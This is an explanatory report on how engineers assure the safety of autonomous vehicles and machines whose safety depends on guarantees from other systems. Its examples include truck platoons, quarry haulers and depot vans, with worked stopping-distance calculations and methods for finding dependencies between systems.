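# Assuring autonomous systems that rely on the assurance of other autonomous systems

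## Why one autonomous system's safety can rest on another's assurance

An autonomous system is a machine that can make decisions without direct human control, such as a self-driving truck or a survey drone. Before it is used where it could hurt people, its makers must give good reasons to think it is safe. Engineers use "assurance" to mean both the justified confidence in its safety and the work that justifies it. They have mostly assured one machine at a time. This approach does not suit machines that cooperate, because the reasons for trusting one can depend on another machine, built by a different company, that the first company's engineers may never have examined.

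The clearest example is truck platooning, in which trucks drive in line at short gaps, partly to save fuel. The European project SARTRE, which began in 2009, required radio messages between the vehicles in addition to each vehicle's own sensors, according to *Reliable and Efficient Broadcast Routing Using Multipoint Relays Over VANET* (2022). A following truck's radar can measure the gap and how fast it is closing, but it detects braking only once the leader has started to slow down, and a radio message can arrive sooner. *Concept framework for the safety assessment of platooning trucks* (2020) sets out a scheme in which the leading truck transmits its intended deceleration with as little delay as possible and brakes no harder than the worst-braking truck in the line can.

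In an illustrative case, one truck follows another 15 metres behind at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), the leader reports the same speed, and both brake at 5 metres per second squared. A vehicle's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, here 49.4 metres. The follower's computer uses the leader's reported speed to calculate where the leader will stop. If the reported speed is 0.5 metres per second too high, the leader stops 2.2 metres short of the calculated point. A delay of 0.3 seconds before the follower brakes uses up another 6.7 metres, leaving about 6 metres of the gap. If the reported speed is 2 metres per second too high, the leader stops 8.5 metres short. With the same delay, the total is 15.2 metres, which exceeds the gap, so the trucks collide.

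### A reading and a claim about the reading

In both cases the follower receives the same reported speed, 22.2 metres per second. To choose a gap, it also needs a claim about that data, for instance that the reported speed is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres per second. Given that bound, its designers can allow for the error by adding 2.2 metres to the gap. Without it, they don't know how much to add, even if the speed is reported to more decimal places.

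The claim covers every message the leader will send while the claim stands, so nothing in a single message can support it. The support comes from how the speed sensor was designed, built and tested. The truck's manufacturer vouches for the claim, and the truck only transmits that assurance.

If the follower only compared the leader's reports with its own radar for a while, it would have little reason to trust later reports. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a rule of thumb: if a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50% chance of running another n hours without failure. An hour of faultless speed reports therefore gives only about even odds that the next hour will be faultless. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone, engineers would have to test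 for about 115,000 years.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if someone has examined a design closely enough to be 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, a test run without failure supports a prediction about ten times as long as it would without that confidence. The manufacturer of the leader's speed sensor and the assessor who checked the manufacturer's work can examine the sensor that closely, but the follower's makers usually cannot. They therefore depend on the manufacturer's and assessor's work, because they can collect as much of the leader's data as they like and still lack the grounds for relying on it.

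### The vocabulary

Several terms recur from here on, and the two trucks supply an example of each.

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, explicitly distinguishes assurance from a guarantee that a system is completely safe. For the leading truck, assurance includes the design reviews and track tests that give its maker grounds to trust the speed sensor.

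A claim is a statement about a system or its surroundings that can be true or false, such as the 0.5 bound above. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim, such as a log of 10,000 kilometres in which engineers compared the sensor with a more accurate instrument. An argument connects the evidence to the claim, usually through layers of smaller claims.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common definition of a safety case, in which the argument and its evidence must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety in a given application and operating environment. Because the case is specific to that environment, a safety case for trucks platooning on dry motorways at up to 80 km/h does not show that the same trucks are safe on an icy mountain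 road.

An integrity level grades how rigorously engineers built a safety function and how rarely it may fail. Road vehicles use the scale ASIL A to D, with D the most demanding. A speed sensor that only feeds a fleet manager's statistics may need no grade at all, while one used to set a 15-metre gap needs a high one. In a claim about speed error, "never" in practice means "rarely enough", and the grade defines how rare that is. Bloomfield and Rushby attach rough failure rates to their own scale: one in a thousand for weak assurance, one in a million for modest and one in a billion for strong. They admit the allocation is speculative.

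A guarantee is a safety property that one system, the providing system, offers with a bound, conditions and an integrity level. For example, the leader might guarantee a speed error of at most 0.5 metres per second at ASIL C, provided both wheel sensors are healthy. A demand is a safety property that another system, the relying system, needs from a neighbour before it can give a guarantee of its own. The follower might demand a speed error of at most 0.8 metres per second at ASIL C or better. The leader's guarantee meets this demand with a margin of 0.3 metres per second. If the follower's other conditions also hold, it can then give a guarantee, perhaps about its own braking, to a third truck behind it. A fault in one of the leader's wheel sensors can therefore undermine the third truck's safety claims.

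### Safe apart, unsafe together

Making each machine safe is not enough, because a combination of safe systems can have hazards that none of them has separately. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, summarises this in *Trustworthy Self-Integrating Systems* (2016) as the principle that safety does not compose. In his medical example, surgeons use a laser in a throat operation while an anaesthesia machine supplies the patient with extra oxygen. Each device can be safe by itself, but a laser fired into oxygen-rich air can burn the patient or start a fire. At present the anaesthetist prevents this by remembering not to supply extra oxygen while the laser is in use.

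The failure occurred because the laser's safety depended on ordinary air, an assumption nobody had to write down until the laser was connected to the rest of the operating theatre. Without that assumption written down, the laser looks like it belongs to the easiest class of combination in *Automated Integration of Potentially Hazardous Open Systems* (Rushby, 2017). Systems in this class guarantee their own safety without assuming anything about their surroundings, so they remain safe when combined. Rushby places the laser and the anaesthesia machine in the hardest class, where the combination creates a new hazard. Most of the difficulty is in noticing that hazard, because once someone has, engineers can disable the laser whenever the oxygen is enriched.

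This solution also makes devices that were safe by themselves depend on trustworthy information from one another. Rushby imagines a laser that sends the anaesthesia machine a request to reduce the oxygen. The anaesthesia machine might be faulty, so the laser needs an interlock that keeps it off until the oxygen level has fallen. The anaesthesia machine, in turn, must not cut a patient's oxygen just because a faulty device requested it. And if a third device, the pulse oximeter on the patient's finger, detects that the patient urgently needs oxygen, the laser must switch off.

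Improving one truck can also make the pair dangerous, even if neither truck is less safe on its own. If the leader gets better brakes and can slow at 7 metres per second squared while the follower still manages 5, the leader stops in 35.3 metres and the follower in 49.4. The difference of 14.1 metres, plus 6.7 for the delay, comes to 20.8 metres, which is more than the 15-metre gap. *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (2023) addresses this problem by having the vehicles agree on a common braking limit. In one scenario with three trucks and two cars, the vehicle with the weakest brakes changed lane and left after 29 seconds, and the others then agreed on a stronger limit. When the leader braked fully at 80 seconds, no vehicles collided. The protocol relies on each vehicle accurately stating how hard it can brake.

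Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures, in which a part breaks, from system failures, in which parts that all work as specified interact in a way nobody foresaw. They count Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among the disasters caused by system failures, alone or combined with component failures. In its guide, Dstl asks who is at fault when two machines each work well alone and fail only together, and which of them should change. Inaction can be as dangerous as interference, so telling every machine to give way to the others is not always safe. For example, a truck that stops for everybody on a motorway is a hazard. Dstl concedes that there are no good answers to these questions yet.

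### Partners nobody has met yet

Examining a pair of systems together before approving either for the road works for two known trucks from one fleet. Trapp (2015), in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, identifies two properties that make this approach fail for other systems. The first is openness, meaning that a system can connect during operation to others its developers did not know about. The second is adaptivity, meaning that a system changes its own structure or behaviour to suit the circumstances, without a person modifying it.

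Because an open system can be connected to others that are not known in advance, the assessor has no fixed combination to examine. In *WAP*, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015) describe a technology that lets an implement, such as a baler, control the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. They judge it infeasible to analyse every configuration in advance. As an illustration, 40 tractor models, 200 implements and 25 types of satellite receiver would make 200,000 combinations, and next year's models would add more. Rushby points out that even an ordinary tractor needs data on the implement's weight, centre of gravity and braking performance to brake safely.

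An adaptive system can change after an assessor has examined it, so the assessment may no longer describe it. Suppose that the leading truck loses a wheel sensor and switches to estimating its speed from satellite signals. It still drives and transmits a speed, but the error bound may now be 1.5 metres per second instead of the 0.5 stated in its certificate. In conventional practice, when a safety-critical system changes, engineers analyse the effects and recheck every part affected. Trapp observes that both steps take a great deal of human work, which people cannot do while the two trucks are driving at 80 km/h.

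Safety standards make little allowance for open systems. As Trapp reads them, they require engineers to consider every operating mode of a system and of all the systems it collaborates with, and the general standard IEC 61508 rules out dynamic reconfiguration as a response to faults. Trapp thinks the standards' methods are out of date, but he calls reasonable their underlying principle that people can certify only what they fully know and understand. He therefore accepts the burden of showing that open systems are at least as safe as conventional ones.

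Current guidance leaves this difficulty unresolved. SACE, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, reached version 1.1 in July 2026. It covers one autonomous system and the things that system meets, including other autonomous systems. Its examples include an office robot encountering other robots and an insulin pump interacting with other medical devices. However, Hawkins and colleagues state that the guidance "does not explicitly consider" the additional implications of several autonomous systems collaborating, and they refer readers elsewhere for examples. They also limit it to work that engineers do before deployment. An engineer who follows SACE for the second truck would therefore analyse its encounters with the first, but would need other guidance to build the first truck's claims into the second truck's safety case or to check those claims on the road.

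*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a 2024 workshop of 30 specialists, describes the assurance of autonomous systems in general as unresolved. Its list of challenges includes groups of robots that adapt or reconfigure themselves.

Research on the problem goes back almost twenty years. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) traces it to Rushby's proposals in 2007 and 2008 to do part of certification while a system is running. The Japanese project DEOS, which ran from 2008 to 2013, worked on keeping open systems dependable as they change. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, make a system's guarantees conditional on neighbouring systems meeting its demands. They appear in a Fraunhofer report, *A safety engineering framework for open adaptive systems* (2011), and in fuller form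 in 2013. A survey by Trapp and Schneider, *Safety assurance of open adaptive systems* (2014), reviewed the use of models at runtime for safety. Digital Dependability Identities, which package a system's safety information so it can travel with the system, followed in 2015, and the *DEIS* (2021) project paper develops them further. Rushby's papers of 2016 and 2017 proposed that machines should prove their joint safety when they connect. The newest approach, *CoSafe* (2026), assesses all the automated vehicles in a traffic scene together and overrides only the unsafe ones, using the positions and intentions that the vehicles themselves report by radio.

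## Finding where a system depends on its neighbours

The laser in Rushby's operating theatre depended on ordinary air, and nobody had written that down. Engineers can't ask a neighbour for a claim, or decide to manage without one, until they know what their own machine assumes about others. Two methods help them find out. SafeSoS, from Mälardalen University in Sweden, starts with a description of a whole work site. Service-oriented component fault trees start with one hazard and work down to its causes. Together they give a procedure of six steps:

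1. List every machine, person and outside service in or near the operating area, and the situations they will meet. The product is a description of the group and its boundary.
2. State what could go wrong for the group as a whole, and how serious it would be. This gives a graded list of hazards.
3. Draw who sends what to whom, which produces an interaction diagram.
4. Work down from each hazard to the failures that could cause it. The product is a fault tree.
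5. Assign each function to a machine and mark every input that comes from outside that machine. These inputs form the dependency list. Each entry gives the supplier, the kind of dependency and the failure that would matter.
6. Join the entries into a dependency graph.

### Kinds of dependency

The kind of dependency determines what assurance an engineer can ask for. An engineer can ask a manufacturer to vouch for a speed sensor, but there is no supplier to ask about the grip of a wet road.

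Part of a classification already exists for road vehicles. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, revised its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (J3216) in April 2025. It covers cooperation by messages between machines. In four entries from 2025, the EU-funded project FAME reproduces the 2021 edition's definitions of Classes A to D: *Status-sharing cooperation* ("Here I am, and here is what I see"), *Intent-sharing cooperation* ("This is what I plan to do"), *Agreement-seeking cooperation* ("Let's do this together") and *Prescriptive cooperation* ("I will do as directed"). These classes match four of the seven kinds below.

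| Kind of dependency | Example | J3216 class |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed behaviour, with no message | The follower's designers assume the leader cannot brake harder than 9.81 m/s² | None |
| A neighbour's data | The leader reports its speed | A, status-sharing |
| A neighbour's declared intention | A car announces a lane change and another makes room | B, intent-sharing |
| An agreed manoeuvre | The vehicles in a platoon settle on a common braking limit | C, agreement-seeking |
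| A command from outside | A depot's computer sends a van the path to follow | D, prescriptive |
| A service | Satellite positioning, or the radio network itself | None of its own |
| Effects through shared surroundings | One machine raises dust that blinds another's camera | None |

The letters of J3216's cooperation classes rank them by how much cooperation each involves, according to FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2025), but they are a poor guide to how much safety depends on a message. Under J3216, every vehicle in Classes B and C is expected to drive competently whatever the others do, and SAE adds that the document does not imply that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. But if a truck 15 metres behind another uses the leader's reported speed to set the gap, the gap is unsafe unless that speed is trustworthy, even though the message is only Class A.

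Data can also be second-hand. In one of FAME's Class A examples, a car shares its own speed and the speed of the car in front of it. A receiver that uses both depends on the sender's speedometer for the first and its radar for the second, so the two need separate entries in the list. A declared or agreed plan also needs two entries, because it may be true when the vehicle sends it and false a second later. FAME notes that, depending on circumstances, vehicles might not follow a plan they agreed to.

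Many functions combine several classes of cooperation. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a motorway merge in which roadside equipment directs the vehicles (Class D) while the vehicles also exchange status or negotiate among themselves (Class A or C). An engineer who recorded the merge only as Class D would miss the messages between vehicles.

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) examines a parcel depot where driverless vans depend most heavily on commands from outside. Sensors around the depot track everything on the floor, and a central computer sends each van a path ten times a second. The analysis lists eight causes of a collision with a pedestrian. Five lie wholly or partly outside the van: a lost radio link, an intermittent one, blind depot sensors, a wrong prediction by the depot's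 computer, and an emergency stop that doesn't work. At higher speeds with people walking about freely, the depot's sensing needs a safety grade of ASIL C, while the van's own obstacle detection and brakes need only the less strict ASIL B. At low speed with people kept out, all three need only ordinary quality management, with no safety grade. The dependency list therefore has to include the operating conditions, because they can make the same dependency trivial or critical.

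The analysis also has to check the arithmetic. Pandey and colleagues require a van to stop if the link is silent for more than 3 seconds. They justify this limit by saying that a van at 15 mph covers 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. It actually covers 20 metres. A limit of 1.5 seconds would keep the van within 10 metres, but would leave no room for braking.

### SafeSoS at a quarry

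Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat (2020), in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, based SafeSoS on experience with a Volvo research project. A system of systems is a group of independent systems that together do something none of them can do alone. At the project's quarry, driverless electric haulers carry crushed rock from a movable crusher to a fixed one, and people drive the excavator and wheel loader that load the haulers. A fleet control server gives each hauler its missions, and a site operator supervises from a control room. Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, in *Controlling interactions with other systems*, describe each hauler as highly dependent on the wireless network and on correct commands from the server.

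SafeSoS describes such a site at three levels, and at each level it separates structure from behaviour.

At the macro level, engineers interview the people who will run the site and list the machines, the weather conditions and everyone who could get hurt. The list includes visitors and rescue teams, who may not know how the site works, and vehicles that might enter without permission. The engineers also describe the site's states, such as morning startup, normal operation, emergency stop and recovery. They then rank the possible losses in a brainstorming session.

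The meso level covers what happens between the machines. System designers and safety engineers record whether the machines communicate directly or through a server, what the messages contain, what people do, and how one machine's state depends on another's. They find most dependencies on data and commands at this level.

At the micro level, developers describe only the internal workings of each machine that matter to the group. For a hauler, that includes how it carries out a remote emergency stop.

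The safety analysis then uses guidewords, which prompt a team to consider one kind of deviation at a time. They come from HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry. For the leading truck's speed message, NO means that nothing arrives, and LATE means that the follower receives a speed the leader no longer has. MORE can apply to the whole site, such as when more machines are running than the engineers planned for. Baumgart and colleagues added INCORRECT after finding that a mission could reach a hauler on time and at the right length but contain the wrong positions or speeds.

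*How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, a follow-up by the same team, applies the meso level to cases where a worker with a handheld remote control has to take a hauler out of the fleet, for example to repair it. The paper compares two designs. In one, the remote control sends a request to the fleet server, which releases the hauler. In the other, it sends the request to the hauler, which then requests its own release from the server.

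The team drew each design as a sequence diagram, a chart of the messages in order. A script turned the diagram into a table with a row for each machine and each message. Engineers filled in how each could fail, why, what the effect would be, and how severe it would be on a scale of 1 to 10. A second script copied the results back into the diagram, and the team could then merge the diagrams of the chosen designs into one architecture for the site.

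In both designs, the server could release the hauler before the remote control had connected to it. Until it connected, there might be no working emergency stop, because the control room's button reaches only haulers under fleet control and the handheld button reaches only the hauler connected to it. A wrong identity number in a single message could also connect the worker to a different hauler, one standing next to people. The team gave risks to human safety a severity of 9. The choice of design also partly determined which machine the engineers had to depend on. The design in which the hauler requests its own release needs fewer messages, but a faulty hauler could then leave the fleet without anyone having asked.

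Baumgart and colleagues think they might otherwise have overlooked risks such as the remote-control takeover. That is their judgement from a single site, and they do not measure how many hazards the process missed.

### From the truck hazard to its five causes

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and shows which failures can cause it. OR gates join failures that are each sufficient, and AND gates join those that must occur together. In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree, which includes the failures it can receive from other components and those it can pass on. A truck maker can therefore write the tree for its own truck without knowing the internal design of anyone else's.

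The service-oriented version organises the tree by what each part does for another. Analysts begin with the service the user wants and work down through the services it uses. When they follow the flow of data instead, they usually begin at the actuators, such as the brakes, and trace back to the sensors. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) begins with "safe platoon driving" for two trucks, with a human driver in the leader. That service uses others, such as one that computes the follower's braking distance, which in turn uses one that provides the follower's speed. For each service, the analysts ask whether its output could be too high, too low, too late or missing. *Towards (Semi-)Automated Synthesis of Runtime Safety Models* (2018) had proposed designing cooperative systems as services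 from the top down, so that engineers would have this structure ready for the safety analysis.

The hazard is a gap between two trucks that is smaller than the safe distance. It belongs to the pair, and Reich and colleagues grade it ASIL D. The safe distance is the distance the follower needs to stop minus the leader's braking distance. The follower's part is the sum of the distance it covers before it reacts, any extra distance if it is still accelerating at that moment, and its braking distance. The calculated safe distance can be too short if any of these three terms is underestimated or if the leader's braking distance is overestimated. The follower may also fail to hold the gap it has calculated. These five causes sit under an OR gate, so any one of them can lead to the hazard.

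| Cause | What it rests on | Does it depend on the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction distance computed too low | Follower's speed; message delay; follower's computing time | Partly, through the message delay |
| Acceleration distance computed too low | Follower's strongest acceleration; the same delay | Only through the delay |
| Follower's braking distance computed too low | Follower's speed and weakest braking; road surface; the same delay | Only through the delay |
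| Leader's braking distance computed too high | Leader's speed and strongest braking; road surface | Yes, directly |
| Realised gap too small | Follower's distance sensing and control | No |

The leader's braking distance depends on its speed, which is data the leader sends, and its strongest braking, which is assumed behaviour unless the leader sends that too. Only too high a speed value is dangerous, because a follower that receives too low a value leaves more room than it needs. The entry in the dependency list can therefore be "leader reports too high a speed", which is narrower than "leader reports a wrong speed" and easier for a manufacturer to provide assurance against.

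Message delay appears in three rows, so a longer delay increases all three distances. In the earlier example of two trucks at 80 km/h, suppose the follower could also be accelerating at 1 metre per second squared when the leader brakes. If the delay doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, the reaction distance grows by 6.7 metres, the acceleration distance by 0.1 and the braking distance by 1.4. The total, 8.2 metres, is more than half of the 15-metre gap. Rain can cause such a delay, since Reich and colleagues note that precipitation affects the wireless link.

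So far the tree contains only functions. Dependencies between the trucks appear when engineers assign each function to a truck. Reich and colleagues make the follower responsible for the gap, because only the follower can bring the platoon to a safe state when the link is down. The leader supplies its own speed, because its internal sensors measure it much better than the follower could from behind. If the leader calculated the gap instead, the follower would have to send the leader its speed and braking ability and wait for an answer. Reich and colleagues' rule of thumb, from earlier projects, is to assign functions so that as few services as possible pass between vehicles.

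### Drawing the graph

To draw the graph, an engineer writes down each claim and adds an arrow from it to everything it needs. Suppose that a third truck joins the platoon and relies on the second truck never to brake harder than a stated limit. The second truck can keep to that limit only while its own gap to the leader is safe. The main arrows are:

```
third truck's safe gap        -> second truck's braking limit
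third truck's safe gap        -> radio network
second truck's braking limit  -> leader's speed error limit
second truck's braking limit  -> radio network
leader's speed error limit    -> left wheel sensor AND right wheel sensor
```

A chain is a path along several arrows. In this example, one chain runs from the third truck's gap to the leader's wheel sensors, even though the third truck may never exchange a message with the leader. A shared supplier is a point where several arrows meet. The radio network is one, and its failure would affect both following trucks at once.

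The road surface belongs in the graph for the same reason. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a vehicle whose steering and braking are separate systems, so that braking can prevent a crash if the steering fails. A slippery road makes both less effective at once, and the vehicle may not slow down in time. The graph shows where to look for such shared causes, but accounting for them is left to checks during operation.

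The word AND in the last line matters because plain arrows do not distinguish a claim that needs both sensors from one that needs either. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), which deals with AI systems built from many separate capabilities, makes the general point that a graph of pairwise links cannot represent a joint requirement without special AND nodes. Fault trees already have AND gates, so an engineer who copies a tree into a graph should keep them.

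A loop is a path that leads back to its start. *CoSafe* gives the example of two automated cars at a junction without signals. A safety system in each car intervenes to avoid a collision, and then each car waits for the other, so neither moves. Engineers need to reason about loops separately, after they have written the claims down. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses a directed acyclic graph, which by definition has no loops. Such a graph suits only dependencies that engineers already know to be free of loops.

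Some dependency loops appear only because of how the diagram is drawn, so it is safer to draw a box for each claim than for each machine. In the scheme where the leader brakes no harder than the worst-braking truck can, a diagram with one box per truck shows a loop, because the leader and the follower depend on each other. With one box per claim, the follower's gap depends on the leader's braking limit, the limit depends on the follower's braking ability, and that ability depends on the follower's brakes, where the path ends.

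### Dependencies that are easy to miss

A table built from messages misses dependencies that involve no message. For example, one machine can affect another through ice, dust or a blocked lane. Redmond's *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (2007) classifies the hazards that arise from combining systems, including those from shared physical space and from changes in the group's membership. Baumgart and colleagues use this classification to judge their own table. They report that the table can reveal hazards from interfaces and shared resources and some from misread messages, but they do not report that it reveals hazards from physical space or changes in membership. Engineers have to use the macro-level description of the site to find those.

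Baumgart and colleagues can follow a failure only through the systems in a given sequence diagram, and they concede that a failure cascading through a larger network is hard to identify. Their diagrams also leave out the machines' internal states, such as whether a hauler is in manual or automatic mode.

A supplier shared by two products can be hard to spot. If two truck makers buy the same satellite receiver, each maker's fault tree may contain it, but neither tree shows that the other truck has one too. Someone has to compare the two trees to find the shared part, and competing companies may not want to do that.

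People and distant controllers tend to be missing as well. In *Towards Safe and Secure Systems of Systems*, Kobetski and Axelsson (2017) analysed a platoon of two vehicles under a central route manager that tells platoons when to form and dissolve. They used STAMP, which treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts, and found 34 unsafe control actions in this simple case. They then looked for reasons the route manager might fail to dissolve a platoon, and several lay outside their model. A higher authority might have told the route manager that platooning was always allowed. At a national border, one route manager might order the platoon to dissolve while the next one did not. A driver might ignore the order to save fuel. The design did not specify whether the driver or the vehicle's computer would receive the order. Kobetski and Axelsson recommend leaving placeholders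 in the analysis for controllers that nobody has specified yet.

Researchers disagree about how well this approach suits groups of systems. *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?* (2018) applied STPA, STAMP's hazard analysis method, to the quarry and reported inadequacies. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, consider it suited to static, single systems and weak on behaviour that emerges in a group. Kobetski and Axelsson agree that it needs more development but would build on it. Their study supports using it at least to analyse the decisions of drivers and route managers, which are missing from a fault tree built from speeds and distances.

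Even a complete list of dependencies goes out of date. Baumgart and colleagues name extra machines, relocated loading points, new routes and software updates as changes that may require engineers to revisit a quarry's safety arguments. Any of these changes can add or alter a dependency, so the engineers have to recheck the list after each one.

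## Deciding whether to rely on a neighbour or assume the worst

Once they have the dependency list, engineers decide for each entry where the missing information will come from. They can assume the worst plausible value, design their own machine to measure the value, or rely on a neighbour's guarantee. In a two-truck platoon, each choice leads to a different following distance, so they can compare the choices in metres.

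### The safe-distance formula

Reich and colleagues define a safe gap with a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of safe automated driving that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye published in 2017. The formula assumes an unlucky sequence of events. The leader brakes as hard as it can, while the follower keeps accelerating until it reacts and then brakes only as hard as its designers can be sure of. The gap is safe if the follower still stops in time:

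```
d = v_F·ρ + ½·a_F·ρ² + (v_F + a_F·ρ)² / (2·b_F) − v_L² / (2·b_L)
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Safe distance (zero if the result is negative) | To be calculated |
| v_F | Follower's speed | 22.2 m/s (80 km/h) |
| v_L | Leader's speed | 22.2 m/s (80 km/h) |
| ρ | Reaction time, from the leader starting to brake to the follower starting to brake | 0.5 s |
| a_F | Follower's strongest acceleration during the reaction time | 1 m/s² |
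| b_F | Follower's weakest braking in an emergency | 6 m/s² |
| b_L | Leader's strongest braking | 9.81, 8 or 6.5 m/s² |

The first term is the distance the follower covers at constant speed before it reacts, 11.1 metres. The second adds 0.1 metres in case it is accelerating. The third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it would then have reached, 43.0 metres. The follower therefore needs 54.3 metres to stop. The last term subtracts the leader's braking distance, because the leader also moves forward while it brakes. A leader with stronger brakes stops in a shorter distance, so the follower needs a larger gap. The formula leaves out the reaction time of the leader's driver because the gap stays the same until that driver brakes.

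| What the follower's designers assume about the leader | Leader's braking distance | Safe gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may brake at 9.81 m/s² | 25.2 m | 29.1 m | 1.3 s |
| It may brake at 8 m/s² | 30.9 m | 23.4 m | 1.1 s |
| It guarantees to brake at no more than 6.5 m/s² | 38.0 m | 16.3 m | 0.7 s |

The guarantee shortens the gap by 12.8 metres compared with the most pessimistic assumption. If the guarantee is false and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 23.4 metres but has only 16.3. It hits the leader about 2.7 seconds after the leader starts to brake, when the leader has almost stopped and the follower is still moving at about 9 metres per second (33 km/h).

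An error in the leader's reported speed has a much smaller effect on the gap needed. If the leader reports 80 km/h but is travelling at 78, its braking distance at 6.5 m/s² is 1.9 metres shorter than the follower's computer calculates. If it is travelling at 76, the difference is 3.7 metres. Engineers who know that the error never exceeds 2 km/h can add 1.9 metres to the gap, making it 18.2 metres.

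### Where each value can come from

A worst-case assumption needs no message and no cooperation from another company, but it needs a justification. Reich and colleagues suggest justifying the braking limit of 9.81 m/s² with physics, since the grip between tyre and road limits how hard a vehicle can brake. *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) gives typical friction coefficients of 0.8 to 1.0 on a dry road. A coefficient of 1.0 corresponds to braking at 9.81 m/s², the acceleration of gravity.

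This assumption makes the follower always leave a long gap, although the leader almost never brakes that hard. A leader that hits a stationary lorry also stops faster than any brakes could stop it, so the assumption does not quite cover the worst case. To limit the damage in such cases, *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* requires a vehicle that predicts a collision to transmit the expected position of impact, and the vehicles behind must try to stop before that point.

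Engineers can sometimes find a better assumption without the neighbour's help. Mascalchi and colleagues take 8 m/s² as the hardest a truck can brake. If the vehicle ahead is certain to be a truck, the follower can use that figure and keep a gap of 23.4 metres. The guarantee of 6.5 m/s² then shortens the gap by only 7.1 metres, not 12.8. Before negotiating with another manufacturer, engineers should compare the guarantee with the best assumption they can defend, which may be much less pessimistic than the limit set by physics.

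A system that measures its present situation can assume the worst case for that situation instead of the worst case for all possible situations. Radio delay is a good candidate for measurement because, in the example, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds about 2.6 metres to the safe gap. In one variant of their platoon, Reich and colleagues split the reaction time into a fixed worst-case value for the follower's computer and a measured value for the radio delay, so the follower can drive closer when the link is fast. They also require engineers to build any such monitor to the integrity level assigned to the hazard it guards against, which is ASIL D for the gap between the trucks.

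The follower's radar can measure the leader's speed but not how hard the leader could brake. The leader may not have this information either. Mascalchi and colleagues explain that a truck's anti-lock brakes reveal the road's maximum grip when the tyres are already using all of it, which on a dry road means during an emergency stop. Engineers have tried to infer the maximum from small amounts of wheel slip in ordinary driving, but the results are unreliable.

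A guarantee can help here because the leader controls its own brakes. *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* treats a follower as safe if it can avoid a collision whatever the vehicle ahead does within its limits. A guarantee from the leader narrows those limits. The leader doesn't need to estimate the road's grip to guarantee that it won't brake harder than 6.5 m/s², because its brake controller only has to enforce a cap.

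That cap lengthens the leader's stopping distance. A truck that could brake at 8 m/s² but limits itself to 6.5 needs 38.0 metres to stop from 80 km/h instead of 30.9. The extra 7 metres gives the follower more room, but engineers who look only at the gap between the trucks will miss that the leader has less room to stop before an obstacle.

A single design can mix all these sources. In the safety concept of Reich and colleagues, the trucks monitor both speeds, and the follower relies on the leader for the leader's speed. The designers use worst-case values for the other quantities, including the leader's braking. With the inputs above and a speed error of at most 2 km/h, such a follower would keep a gap of about 30.3 metres. A false speed claim from the leader would reduce the safety margin by a metre or two. The follower does not rely on the leader to limit its braking in an emergency, since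 a false claim about that could cause a serious crash.

### The gaps that truck projects accepted

The European project ENSEMBLE, in which seven truck brands drove in one platoon, began with a design that had a 0.8-second gap between trucks and a responsible driver in each. At 80 km/h that gap is 17.8 metres, close to the gap in the example with a guarantee. The project's preliminary safety analysis rated this design ASIL D. According to Mascalchi and colleagues, the resulting safety requirements were too strict for a first version that manufacturers could introduce soon, given the state of technology and regulation.

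The partners replaced the design with two others. They built and tested the Platooning Support Function, in which the driver remains responsible and has time to react because the gap is about 1.5 seconds or more. They specified the Platooning Autonomous Function only on paper. In that design only the first truck has a driver, and the gap can shrink to 0.3 seconds.

At 80 km/h, a 1.5-second gap is 33 metres, which is more than the 29.1 metres an automatic follower in the example would need if it assumed the worst about the leader's brakes. ENSEMBLE chose 1.5 seconds for the sake of human drivers, but at that distance a system with the example's reaction time and brakes would gain nothing from a guarantee about the leader's braking.

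ENSEMBLE's simulations show why the shorter gap was hard to defend. They assume two trucks at 90 km/h on a dry road, with the leader braking at 8 m/s²:

| Follower's braking | Smallest time gap without a collision | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | 7.5 m |
| 7 m/s² | 0.5 s | 12.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0.8 s | 20 m |
| 5 m/s² | 1.2 s | 30 m |
| 4 m/s² | 1.8 s | 45 m |

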